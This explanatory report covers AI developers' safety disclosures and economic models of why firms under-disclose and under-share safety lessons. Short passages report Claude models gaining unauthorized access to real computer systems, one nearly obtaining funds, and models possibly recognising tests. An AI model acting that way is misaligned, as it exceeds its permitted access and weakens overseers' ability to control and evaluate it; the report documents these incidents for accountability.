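# Transparency about AI safety practices: the case from shared lessons, informed investment and user choice

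## What do AI developers disclose about safety, and who is meant to use it?

Transparency about AI safety practices means that AI developers publish how they test their models for danger, what safeguards they use, how they decide whether to release a model, and what has gone wrong. The debate centres on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. These companies began publishing this material voluntarily. Laws in California and the European Union now cover some of it, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices correspond to those laws.

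Publishing information about safety practices takes a company's time and informs its rivals. One set of arguments for publishing is that other developers, investors and customers will use the information. These readers mostly get four kinds of document.

### The four kinds of document

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI, and has rewritten it several times since. The version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Its core is a table whose left column lists capabilities that would call for stronger protection, such as significantly helping people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.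 The middle column describes what Anthropic itself plans to do about each capability. For such weapons, it plans to use classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), access controls, and bounties for outsiders who find a way round them. The right column describes what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

The table's column of industry-wide measures is not a promise. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Some of the thresholds are quite exact, though. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. OpenAI's counterpart, the *Preparedness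 Framework* (2025), is also changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after an unreleased model, Astra, came close to its "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

A **system card** is a document that a developer releases with a particular model to report which tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. In its card for o1-preview, released in September 2024, OpenAI gave results on biological risk, which it had measured partly with multiple-choice questions. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from the AI news site Transformer, quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing the results at all but could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. Developers sometimes publish cards late or not at all. Google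 released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1.

A **risk report** covers a company over a period rather than a single release. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* describes it as a review of the evidence on the present and near-future level of catastrophic risk at a company. In a safety case, by contrast, the company argues that its system is safe. Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months. The one published in August 2026 is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

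Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic presents its argument as numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

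In its risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to ship. For eleven months Anthropic had not run its biological-weapon classifiers on conversations with contractors, a detail that most coverage passed over but The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers know this only because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and GovAI cautions that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review has begun on a small scale. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from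 Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing.

An **incident report** describes a safety failure, its cause and what the company changed afterwards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI shows roughly what a full report includes. Companies that sign it must tell the authorities the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. They must send the first notice within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

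On July 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic publicly reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A month later, it described changes to its alignment and security work. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered: which models and dates the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had searched came from, whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds.

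### What stays private

None of these documents includes the model itself, and a developer can publish the documents or the model without the other. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards. Training code and data would help a rival build something similar. A company may put its weights online and say little about testing, while Anthropic publishes long accounts of its testing and treats theft of its weights as one of the dangers it must guard against. Anthropic also reserves the right to redact passages before publication if they would reveal trade secrets or training methods, help an attacker, break the law or expose someone's private details. It undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain why.

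Advocates of transparency about safety practices want evidence about risk and about how a company handles it. Making model weights or code freely available, which is what "open" AI means here, is a separate proposal with different dangers.

### Three claims and what each requires

The peer-learning claim is that developers learn from the failures and methods that other developers disclose. It holds only if someone at a rival company changes a test, a safeguard or a training run because of what they read. A disclosed lesson is close to what economists call a *public good*: one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. If OpenAI publishes the cause of a failure, Google and Anthropic can both use the lesson, and OpenAI cannot easily charge them for it.

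The Future Society, a governance nonprofit, makes this case for a national database of AI incidents. Its Caroline Jeanmarie told Bloomberg Government that companies could investigate the root cause if they could see several incidents together (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents case studies of misuse by customers from December 2025 to August 2026, and Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes that the company urges competitors to look for similar abuse and prevent it.

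The argument about investors is that people who finance AI companies price risk better when they know about safety practices. For disclosure to work this way, investors must pay less for shares in a developer with weak practices, charge it more to borrow, or decline to invest, and the difference must be large enough for its managers to care. The argument assumes an *information asymmetry*, in which the seller knows more about a product's quality or risk than the buyer or investor does. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 notices about AI that US companies had filed with the securities regulator and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. It concludes that investors lack the information they need to make decisions.

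The investors who might use safety disclosures now extend well beyond venture funds. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. In its filing for the sale, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

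The argument from user choice is that people and businesses choose safer providers when they can compare them. This influences a developer only if enough customers switch providers, or pay more to stay, for the developer to notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes something similar in an essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and disputes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested in X", where X is the practice. His evidence concerns job candidates, and he says only that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic with customers. Mowshowitz also doubts the recruits' explanations, because someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite the practice whether or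 not it swayed them.

Even perfectly informed customers and shareholders might not care enough about safety. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, and the worst harms that developers test for are externalities. A pathogen made with a model's help would mostly harm people who had never bought the product or owned a share. A customer who knows this can still rationally choose a cheaper, more dangerous model. Better information corrects the asymmetry, but it reduces the externality only to the extent that customers and investors care about other people or expect lawsuits and regulation to make them bear the cost.

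The three claims can therefore succeed or fail separately, and each requires different information. A rival's engineer wants to know the technical cause of a failure, an investor wants to know what it could cost, and a hospital choosing a chatbot wants information it can compare with the competing offer. *Building trust in AI*, an OECD post about Anthropic's Transparency Hub, says that standard model cards "often fail to communicate key information to non-specialists", which is why Anthropic also writes a simplified version.

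### Who makes the argument

The best-known early statement comes from two people who had disagreed in public. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, took different views of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The following month they published a joint proposal, Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), and called transparency "the key to making AI go well". They wanted developers to do four things, by law or voluntarily:

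- tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, without revealing how (the government could pass the news on and keep the company anonymous);
- publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow;
- publish their reasons for thinking a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions, for outsiders to criticise but not for a regulator to approve;
- protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

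OpenAI has since done something close to the first of these. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had concluded only the night before.

Ball and Kokotajlo worried about an information asymmetry between the companies and the public, who cannot deliberate about systems they know nothing about. They mention users mainly as people who could help find faults by distinguishing intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. That is useful to safety research, but it is different from choosing between products. Their main argument for transparency is accountability to government and the public, which is separate from the three claims and outside the scope of this report.

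Anthropic came closer to the user claim in July 2025. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to release a system card with each new model. It argued that this would let the public and policymakers "distinguish between responsible and irresponsible practices" and would also shed light on the industry's best practices, which begins a peer-learning argument. Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, impose civil penalties, and give developers 30 days to correct a violation. Neither it nor Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal mentions investors. Anthropic was mostly asking for legal minimums that it already met. By late 2026, Amodei wanted much more, including mandatory outside testing and regulators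 who could block a release, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, makes the peer-learning claim most plainly. It runs a voluntary reporting scheme for AI companies on behalf of the G7 governments, and twenty organisations took part in the round published in April 2025. The OECD's post *G7 AI transparency reporting* says the reports give companies "concrete examples of how peers are operationalising AI governance" and so let them learn from different approaches. Several participants also found that writing a report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff, a benefit that does not depend on outside readers.

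The same post briefly mentions customers and investors. Some companies treated their report as a way to reassure clients, and the post suggests that the OECD might involve investors later. But the participants strongly objected to anyone ranking the reports, because this could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. A customer who wants to choose the safer provider needs something close to that ranking, yet a ranking is likely to penalise companies for candid accounts of failure, which are the most useful reports for a rival's engineers.

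## Why would developers not tell buyers and investors enough on their own?

If customers and investors prefer safe products, a developer with good safety practices should want to disclose them, so it is not obvious why anyone should have to ask, let alone pass a law. Economists have two well-known results about whether sellers volunteer what they know, with nearly opposite implications. Buyers who cannot judge quality may drive good products off the market, but sellers who can prove their quality will almost all do so without being told to. AI looks closer to the first case, though not for every kind of buyer or risk.

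### When buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones

The pessimistic result comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which takes used cars as its example. The owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", American slang for one that keeps breaking down, but the buyer does not.

The same reasoning applies when the quality in question is safety. Suppose half the products for sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, 70. At that price, sellers of safe products lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, the price falls to 40. Each lost sale of a safe product wastes 20, the difference between its value to a buyer and its cost to supply.

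A few unsafe sellers do not drive out the safe ones. If the unsafe share is λ, buyers will pay 100 − 60λ. Safe sellers stay as long as that price is at least 80, which means that at most a third of the products are unsafe. If the share is higher, all the safe sellers leave.

In Akerlof's own model, no cars are sold at all, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. He assumed that the quality of cars was spread evenly across a range starting at zero, and that buyers valued each car at one and a half times what it was worth to its owner. At any price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and three-quarters of p to a buyer. Buyers will therefore not pay p. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money cheated customers lose.

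A careful AI developer whose customers pay it too little is more likely to cut the testing they cannot see than to close down. In the example, a company able to supply either version gets 70 for both and saves 50 by supplying the unsafe one. Akerlof also points out that where buyers judge by an average, the rewards for good quality go mostly to the whole group of sellers. If one developer spends another month testing, it may slightly improve the public's opinion of AI companies in general, and its rivals get most of the benefit.

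Investors can face the same problem. Suppose two developers are each worth 100 if they avoid ruin and 0 if they don't. The careful one has a 2% chance of ruin, so it is worth 98, and the careless one has a 20% chance, so it is worth 80. Investors who can't tell them apart pay the average of 89 for either. The careful developer therefore sells for 9 less than it is worth, and the careless one for 9 more.

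Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that investors in AI are in this position. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies do, because a 2012 US law, the JOBS Act, lets private companies raise vast sums without public filings. They want companies to disclose ordinary commercial risks, such as outages, failures that require compensating many customers, and dependence on a single chip supplier. They do not think stories of runaway superintelligence belong in corporate filings. Judging by the warning in its share filing, Anthropic disagreed.

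*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economic research, compares disclosure with other ways of dealing with hidden quality: brands, warranties, licensing and the buyer's own experience. Buyers learn little from experience when they rarely buy a product or cannot trace a failure to a defect. For example, a patient whose operation goes wrong often cannot tell whether the medical staff were at fault. Warranties tend to cover narrow matters such as complete breakdown, and licensing mostly checks inputs such as training and staffing.

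Experience and brand are a reasonable guide to the everyday qualities of an AI product, but a poor guide to the rare dangers that safety frameworks deal with. A business that uses a chatbot every day soon learns whether it writes good code, but learns almost nothing about whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen or whether the developer's security would stop a thief.

### Why good firms might disclose without a law

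Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in another paper that year, gave the argument for optimism about voluntary disclosure. They assumed that a seller can prove its quality at no cost and that buyers know this. Buyers should then conclude that a seller who keeps quiet has something bad to hide.

If five firms sell products worth 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 and all of them keep quiet, buyers will pay the average, 50. The firm whose product is worth 90 can get more by proving it, so it discloses. The average for the four silent firms is then 40, so the firm at 70 discloses too. That lowers the average to 30, so the firm at 50 discloses, which lowers it to 20, so the firm at 30 does the same. Only the firm at 10 has no reason to disclose, but it gains nothing by staying silent, because buyers have worked out what its product is worth. Economists call this *unraveling*.

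In the earlier market of safe and unsafe products, a free and trustworthy test would solve the problem. Safe sellers would prove their products were safe and charge up to 100, and sellers who refused the test would get 40.

*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), a set of lecture notes for economics students at MIT, treats unraveling as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. In Akerlof's result, sellers have no credible way to prove quality, so bad products lower the price of good ones. If sellers can prove quality, good products lower the price of bad ones, even if the sellers and products are the same.

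Industries have sometimes created their own ways to prove product quality. In 1894, American fire insurers set up a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical fittings for a fee. Dranove and Jin note that this let good manufacturers distinguish themselves from inferior ones.

Dranove and Jin conclude from studies of other markets that unraveling often does not happen. If it worked fully in AI, customers would treat a missing system card as evidence of bad results, every developer except the worst would hurry to publish one, and a disclosure law would be pointless. The reasons it often fails are fairly well understood, and simple calculations show how much each one matters.

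### Where unraveling stops

The first assumption to drop is that disclosure costs nothing. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) are the usual references for costly disclosure. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, proving it costs a firm 20, and buyers reason correctly. Let x be the quality of a firm that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it receives x − 20. If it stays silent, it receives x/2, because buyers assume it has the average quality of silent firms, which range from 0 to x. Setting x − 20 equal to x/2 gives x = 40, so firms above 40 disclose and the other 40% do not. The cutoff is always twice the cost, so no firm discloses when the cost is 50 or more.

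Disclosure could take an AI developer staff time, require outside testers, or help rivals who read the document. A later section discusses how much rivals gain in practice.

In a similar example from Autor, owners of paintings can pay $5,000 for an appraisal, and buyers value each painting at one and a half times its worth to the owner. Only paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners get appraised, and the rest do not sell at all. Silence is less damaging for an AI developer, which will probably go on selling at a discount. The developer has already paid to train its model and gets little from leaving it unused, whereas the owner of an unsold painting can keep and enjoy it.

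Next, suppose disclosure is free again but half of buyers are too trusting and take silence to mean average quality, 50. The other half correctly infer that only firms below the cutoff x stay silent, so they value a silent firm's product at x/2. A silent firm sells half its output to each group at the value that group assigns, so its average revenue is 25 + x/4. A firm at the cutoff earns the same by disclosing, which would bring in x, as by staying silent. Setting the two equal gives a cutoff of about 33. A third of firms therefore stay silent even though disclosure is free, and the trusting buyers pay them 50 for products that are worth less than 17 on average.

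Naivety does less damage when fewer buyers are trusting. If only a tenth are, the cutoff below which firms stay silent falls to about 9. But the effects of trusting buyers and disclosure costs add up. If half of buyers are trusting and disclosure costs 20, the cutoff is 60.

Ronald Dye (1985) added another reason, which is that a firm may have no information to disclose. Buyers then cannot assume that a silent firm has bad results, so a firm that does have them can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no results. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, one firm in ten has no test results, and buyers cannot tell which firms those are. Even if disclosure is free and every buyer reasons correctly, firms that know their quality is below about 24 will keep quiet. If half of all firms have no results, the cutoff rises to about 41.

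I think this obstacle fits AI best, because testing models for dangerous abilities is new and difficult, and a developer may honestly not have finished or not have known how to start. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, customers could not tell whether the results were bad, late or incomplete. By Dye's reasoning, a company also has some motive not to test, which is a problem for the reliability of disclosures.

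Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have many attributes and customers want different things, a firm may withhold information even if disclosing it is free and its product is good. AI models have many attributes. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may reassure a school and annoy a virology laboratory, so a developer that advertises a strict filter cannot assume that every customer will pay more for it.

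All of this assumes that buyers can check a firm's claims. If they cannot, every firm will say its quality is 100, buyers will ignore all of them, and the market will return to Akerlof's result. Dranove and Jin's definition of quality disclosure includes a seller's own statements only if someone independent can verify them. Much of what AI developers publish would be hard to verify in this way. An outsider can confirm that a safety framework exists, but usually cannot rerun the tests in a system card on the same version of the model with its safeguards removed. Penalties for false statements can partly replace direct checking by discouraging lying, but someone still has to detect the false statements.

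None of this shows that governments should require every firm to disclose. In the example with a cost of 20, the silent firms have an average quality of 20 and buyers pay them 20, which is right on average. A mandate would make each of those firms spend 20 to reveal its exact quality, and if nothing else changed, the money would be wasted. The benefit has to come from how customers and firms respond. Some customers might stop buying the worst products, or choose one that suits them better. Firms would also have more reason to improve. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that improves from 10 to 30 still gets 20 for its product, so it has no reason to improve unless it can get past 40. If buyers could see its quality, the same improvement would raise its price by 20. For AI safety, this incentive to improve is by far the strongest argument for a mandate.

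### How people read silence

Researchers can directly test the assumption about trusting buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) did so with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, had private information and decided whether to disclose it. The other, the receiver, then had to act on what the sender had or had not revealed. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs so that they could compare the players' expectations with their actions.

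Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. If unraveling worked, they would have disclosed even fairly unfavourable information, because receivers would have assumed something worse from silence. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate.

The receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of silence. Jin and colleagues found this problem when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their decisions, and AI customers may not get it either. Someone who regularly eats at a secretive restaurant gets feedback quickly, possibly by getting food poisoning. But customers of a developer that says nothing about biological risk could go years without learning whether its silence hid anything, and they might find out only through a catastrophe.

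A laboratory game doesn't measure how suspicious a hospital's purchasing department or a pension fund would be. Professional investors have practice at reading omissions, and a large customer can refuse to buy until the developer answers its questions. The one-half share of trusting buyers in the calculation above is only an illustration. But the experiment does show that people can fail to draw the right conclusion from silence, even in a game far simpler than choosing an AI model. Claims that the market will punish developers for staying silent therefore need evidence from actual AI customers and investors.

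### Why the usual incentives are weak in AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They started from the standard view that customers, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to make safe products, and argued that each of these incentives is weaker for AI than for most products.

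Customers can reward safety if they have accurate information, prefer safer products and act on that preference. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI customers would have the information. People cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and complex machine learning models are no easier to judge, partly because even experts struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision. Waiting to see which products fail may be acceptable for phones, but it is a bad plan when a failure could be irreversible. Askell and colleagues expected such failures to become more likely as systems grew more capable and people relied on them more.

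The aviation example also shows the limits of this objection. Passengers fly quite safely without knowing anything about the software, because other people can examine the aircraft and ground it, and because crashes cost airlines and manufacturers a lot of money. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about pharmaceutical companies, which also gain from being first. They argue that these companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failure. Uninformed customers are therefore a serious problem mainly where those protections are missing.

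Liability is the second protection, but it has gaps. Some harms are too diffuse to attribute to anyone, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Others could cost far more than a company or its insurer could pay, and the company may give these too little weight because it can lose only what it owns. Courts also act after the harm, which is little use if the harm is catastrophic.

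Askell and colleagues thought regulation would be hard to get right because regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, companies could move to another country, and slow rules would not keep up with the technology. They also noted that very little regulation was aimed at AI, which was true in 2019 but no longer is, given the laws in California and the European Union. Lack of expertise is still a problem. A regulator who cannot judge how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and better disclosure is one of the few things that would help with both errors.

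Askell and colleagues also argue that developers themselves may not know how dangerous their systems are, because nobody can test every possible input and the science of measuring risk is immature. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it hides nothing. This complicates the case for transparency, because a company cannot disclose what it does not know. Disclosure can still reveal the gaps in its knowledge, though. Anthropic's risk report, for example, lists possible errors that a careful reader could not learn about from a confident summary.

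Competition makes each of these weaknesses worse. If the first company to release a system gains the most, a developer loses more by spending time on safety, and one that cuts its testing puts pressure on the others to do the same. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, since followers can learn from a leader's research and from the market's response. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, but they do not find this realistic. Employees and managers often care whether their products hurt people. Still, a well-intentioned company with less scrupulous rivals may end up less cautious than it would like, and publishing its intentions does not remove that pressure.

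### What better information cannot fix

So far the buyer has mostly been the person at risk, so giving buyers the information they lacked has protected them. When the harm is an externality, meaning it falls on people outside the sale, even perfect disclosure to buyers may change little.

In a variant of the earlier example, both products are worth 100 to the buyer. The safe one still costs 80 to supply, while the unsafe one costs 50 but does 60 worth of harm to people who didn't buy it. Counting everyone, the safe product creates a gain of 20 and the unsafe one a loss of 10. Even if all sellers publish complete and accurate safety reports and every buyer reads them, a buyer who cares only about price and usefulness will choose the unsafe product, because it works just as well and can sell for 30 less. The reports make a difference only if buyers weigh harm to strangers at least half as heavily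 as the same harm to themselves, since half of 60 is the 30 they save.

Investors also have too little financial reason to care about harm to the public. Suppose a developer is worth 100 and its model has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 worth of harm to the public. The expected harm is 10, so a safeguard that costs 5 and removes the danger is clearly worth having. But the shareholders can lose at most the 100 that the company is worth, even if a court makes it pay everything it has, so the risk costs them only 1 on average. Well-informed shareholders who care only about returns would vote against the safeguard. Disclosure would make the share price more accurate, but the price would still leave out most of the harm.

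How far this matters depends on the defect. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes can kill the driver as well as pedestrians, so a driver who learns about the fault and gets it fixed protects both. Some AI failures are similar. A hospital that buys a chatbot prone to wrong medical advice risks its own patients and money, so it has a strong reason to use a good safety report if it can get one.

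Other harms fall almost entirely on people who are not the customers. Courts buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and Askell and colleagues point out that bias in it hurts the defendants more than the courts. Help with a biological weapon is the extreme case, since the attacker may be a paying customer, and the developer's other customers may even prefer a model that refuses fewer questions. The developer's incentives in such cases change only if someone makes it pay for the harm or forbids the dangerous practice. Published evidence can help a court or a regulator do that, but it gives customers much less reason to act.

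## Why might rival companies share too few safety lessons, and how have other industries dealt with it?

Engineers at other AI developers can understand a technical failure better than most customers or investors can, and they have their own reasons to avoid repeating it. But it is hard to get a company to write a report on its failure, because the company pays for the report and its rivals get most of the benefit.

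### Why nobody writes the report

Suppose five developers train similar models, and one discovers that its safety filter fails when users write in an uncommon language. Investigating the fault and writing it up costs the company 3. It gets 1 back, because its staff understand the filter better afterwards. Each of the other four saves 2 by not having to discover the fault for itself. The total benefit is 9, so the group gains 6 after costs. But the company that writes the report loses 2, so it won't write one if it counts only its own costs and benefits. The other four have the same reason not to report their own failures, so none of the five shares what it learns.

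If all five companies wrote up one failure each, every company would lose 2 on its own report and save 8 from the others' reports, for a net gain of 6. This is the usual problem with public goods, which people undersupply because they can use what others supply without contributing.

Competition makes the problem worse. A rival that avoids a month of repairs by using a shared lesson can release its next model a month sooner. Suppose each rival's saving costs the company that shared the lesson a further 0.5 in lost business, or 2 in all across four rivals.

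| | Without rivalry | With rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Author's result if it alone writes | −2 | −4 |
| Group's gain from one report | 6 | 4 |
| Each company's gain if all five write | 6 | 4 |
| Gain to a company that stays silent while the other four write | 8 | 8 |

Sharing is still good for the group, and would be until the author lost 1.5 from each rival's saving. But a company now gives up 4 instead of 2 by writing when the others write.

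Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes solve this by reciprocity. Suppose all five agree to write, and all stop for good if any of them fails to. A company that goes silent gets 8 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps writing gets 6 every round. Without rivalry, a company does better by writing as long as the chance of another round is more than one in four. With rivalry, writing brings only 4 a round, so the chance must be more than one in two. A developer that expects to pull far ahead of the others soon may doubt that the chance is that high.

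Reciprocity also requires companies to notice when one of them breaks the agreement, which is hard because a company that reports nothing may have had no failures to report.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- high trust: each expects the others to cooperate;
- shared upside: all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
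- low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation;
- shared downside: all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Let p be the probability that the other companies cooperate. A company should cooperate if p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d, where a is what it gets if everyone cooperates, b is what it gets if it cooperates alone, c is what it gets if it exploits the others' cooperation without cooperating itself, and d is what it gets if nobody cooperates.

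We can apply this to the five developers by treating the other four as acting together. Without rivalry, a is 6, b is −2, c is 8 and d is 0. The left side is then 8p − 2 and the right side is 8p, so writing is worse by 2 whatever p is. In a single round, even a company that is certain its rivals will publish does best by reading their reports and writing none.

Reducing the advantage of staying silent is much more useful. If companies exchange reports only with others that contribute, a silent company gets nothing, and c falls from 8 to 0. Writing a report is then worthwhile whenever p is above a quarter, so trust starts to matter. Rivalry raises this threshold only slightly, to a third, because companies that contribute nothing cannot read the author's report and use it to compete. This is the main economic argument for closed exchanges, although customers and investors cannot read the reports.

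An exchange can reduce authors' exposure by removing names, protecting authors from punishment, or asking for a two-page form instead of a long investigation. If writing a report took 1 unit of effort instead of 3, an author without rivals would break even on its own report. Companies gain more from sharing when they use similar systems, because more of each lesson carries over.

If the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, a developer benefits when its rivals avoid accidents, which can reverse the effect of rivalry. Suppose a developer writes up a safety lesson, and each rival's saving brings that developer a gain of 0.5 instead of a loss of 0.5. With four rivals, the developer gains 2, which exactly offsets its loss from writing. Any larger gain makes writing worthwhile even if nobody reciprocates.

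Askell and colleagues warn that the model is too simple. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and they may disagree about whether one of them has kept its word. A developer could publish a bland account of a serious failure and claim to have done its part.

### When shared lessons replace a company's own work

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to tell each other about computer break-ins. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other.

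In the simplest version, a partner's shared work is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. Suppose each of two firms would spend 10 alone, and each passes on half the value of its work to the other. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets another 3.3 worth of protection from its partner, so it is as secure as before and has saved a third of the money.

Security can also improve. In another of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that would lose 100 in a break-in spends 9 on security and has a 10% chance of a break-in. If its partner shares work worth 3, the firm cuts its own spending to 4, but the chance of a break-in falls to 5%. In a third example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the extra risk adds to its expected losses.

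That third case matters more for AI than for ordinary computer security. In the model, a firm bears the whole loss from a break-in, so it can sensibly accept slightly more risk to save money. But if an AI developer runs fewer tests because a rival has published its own, the public may bear the extra risk.

Gordon and colleagues also show that if each firm can choose how much to share, neither shares anything, even in their main model, which leaves out rivalry. A firm gains by sharing nothing because its partner then has to spend more on protection, and the firm benefits from whatever the partner still shares. In the simplest version, if one firm shares nothing while its partner still passes on half, the partner spends the full 10. The first firm gets 5 of protection from its partner and spends only 5 itself, instead of 6.7.

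One proposal is to charge each firm for the losses its partner actually suffers and refund a fixed amount. Each firm would then care about its partner's break-ins as much as its own. But someone would have to measure those losses, which is difficult for a stolen database and would be harder for the kinds of harm AI developers worry about.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, when customers know that two competing firms share security information, they trust both firms more and buy more. When one firm shares more or spends more on security, the other responds by doing more of both.

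Gal-Or and Ghose even find that two firms share more when their products are close substitutes, whereas rivalry made sharing harder in the five-developer example. This is because firms selling similar products have a strong incentive to avoid price wars, and the extra demand lets both charge more. That is good for the firms but less obviously good for customers, and it may raise competition law concerns, which a later section covers.

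This result depends on customers caring. If a rival's openness did not increase a firm's sales, the two firms would share nothing. Even when customers do care, the firms never share everything, because information can leak. In January 2003, the company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a US centre that collected reports of security flaws, after accusing CERT of passing one of the company's reports to potential competitors.

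The two models reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about what shared information does. Gordon and colleagues assume that a partner's information never makes a firm's own spending more productive, so sharing cannot lead it to spend more. In AI, sharing could lead a developer to spend either less or more on safety. A ready-made filter lets other developers skip some work, but a report that AI models behave better when they recognise a test gives them a reason to build new tests. Warnings like this are more likely to increase the industry's total effort on safety.

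### Confidential reporting in aviation

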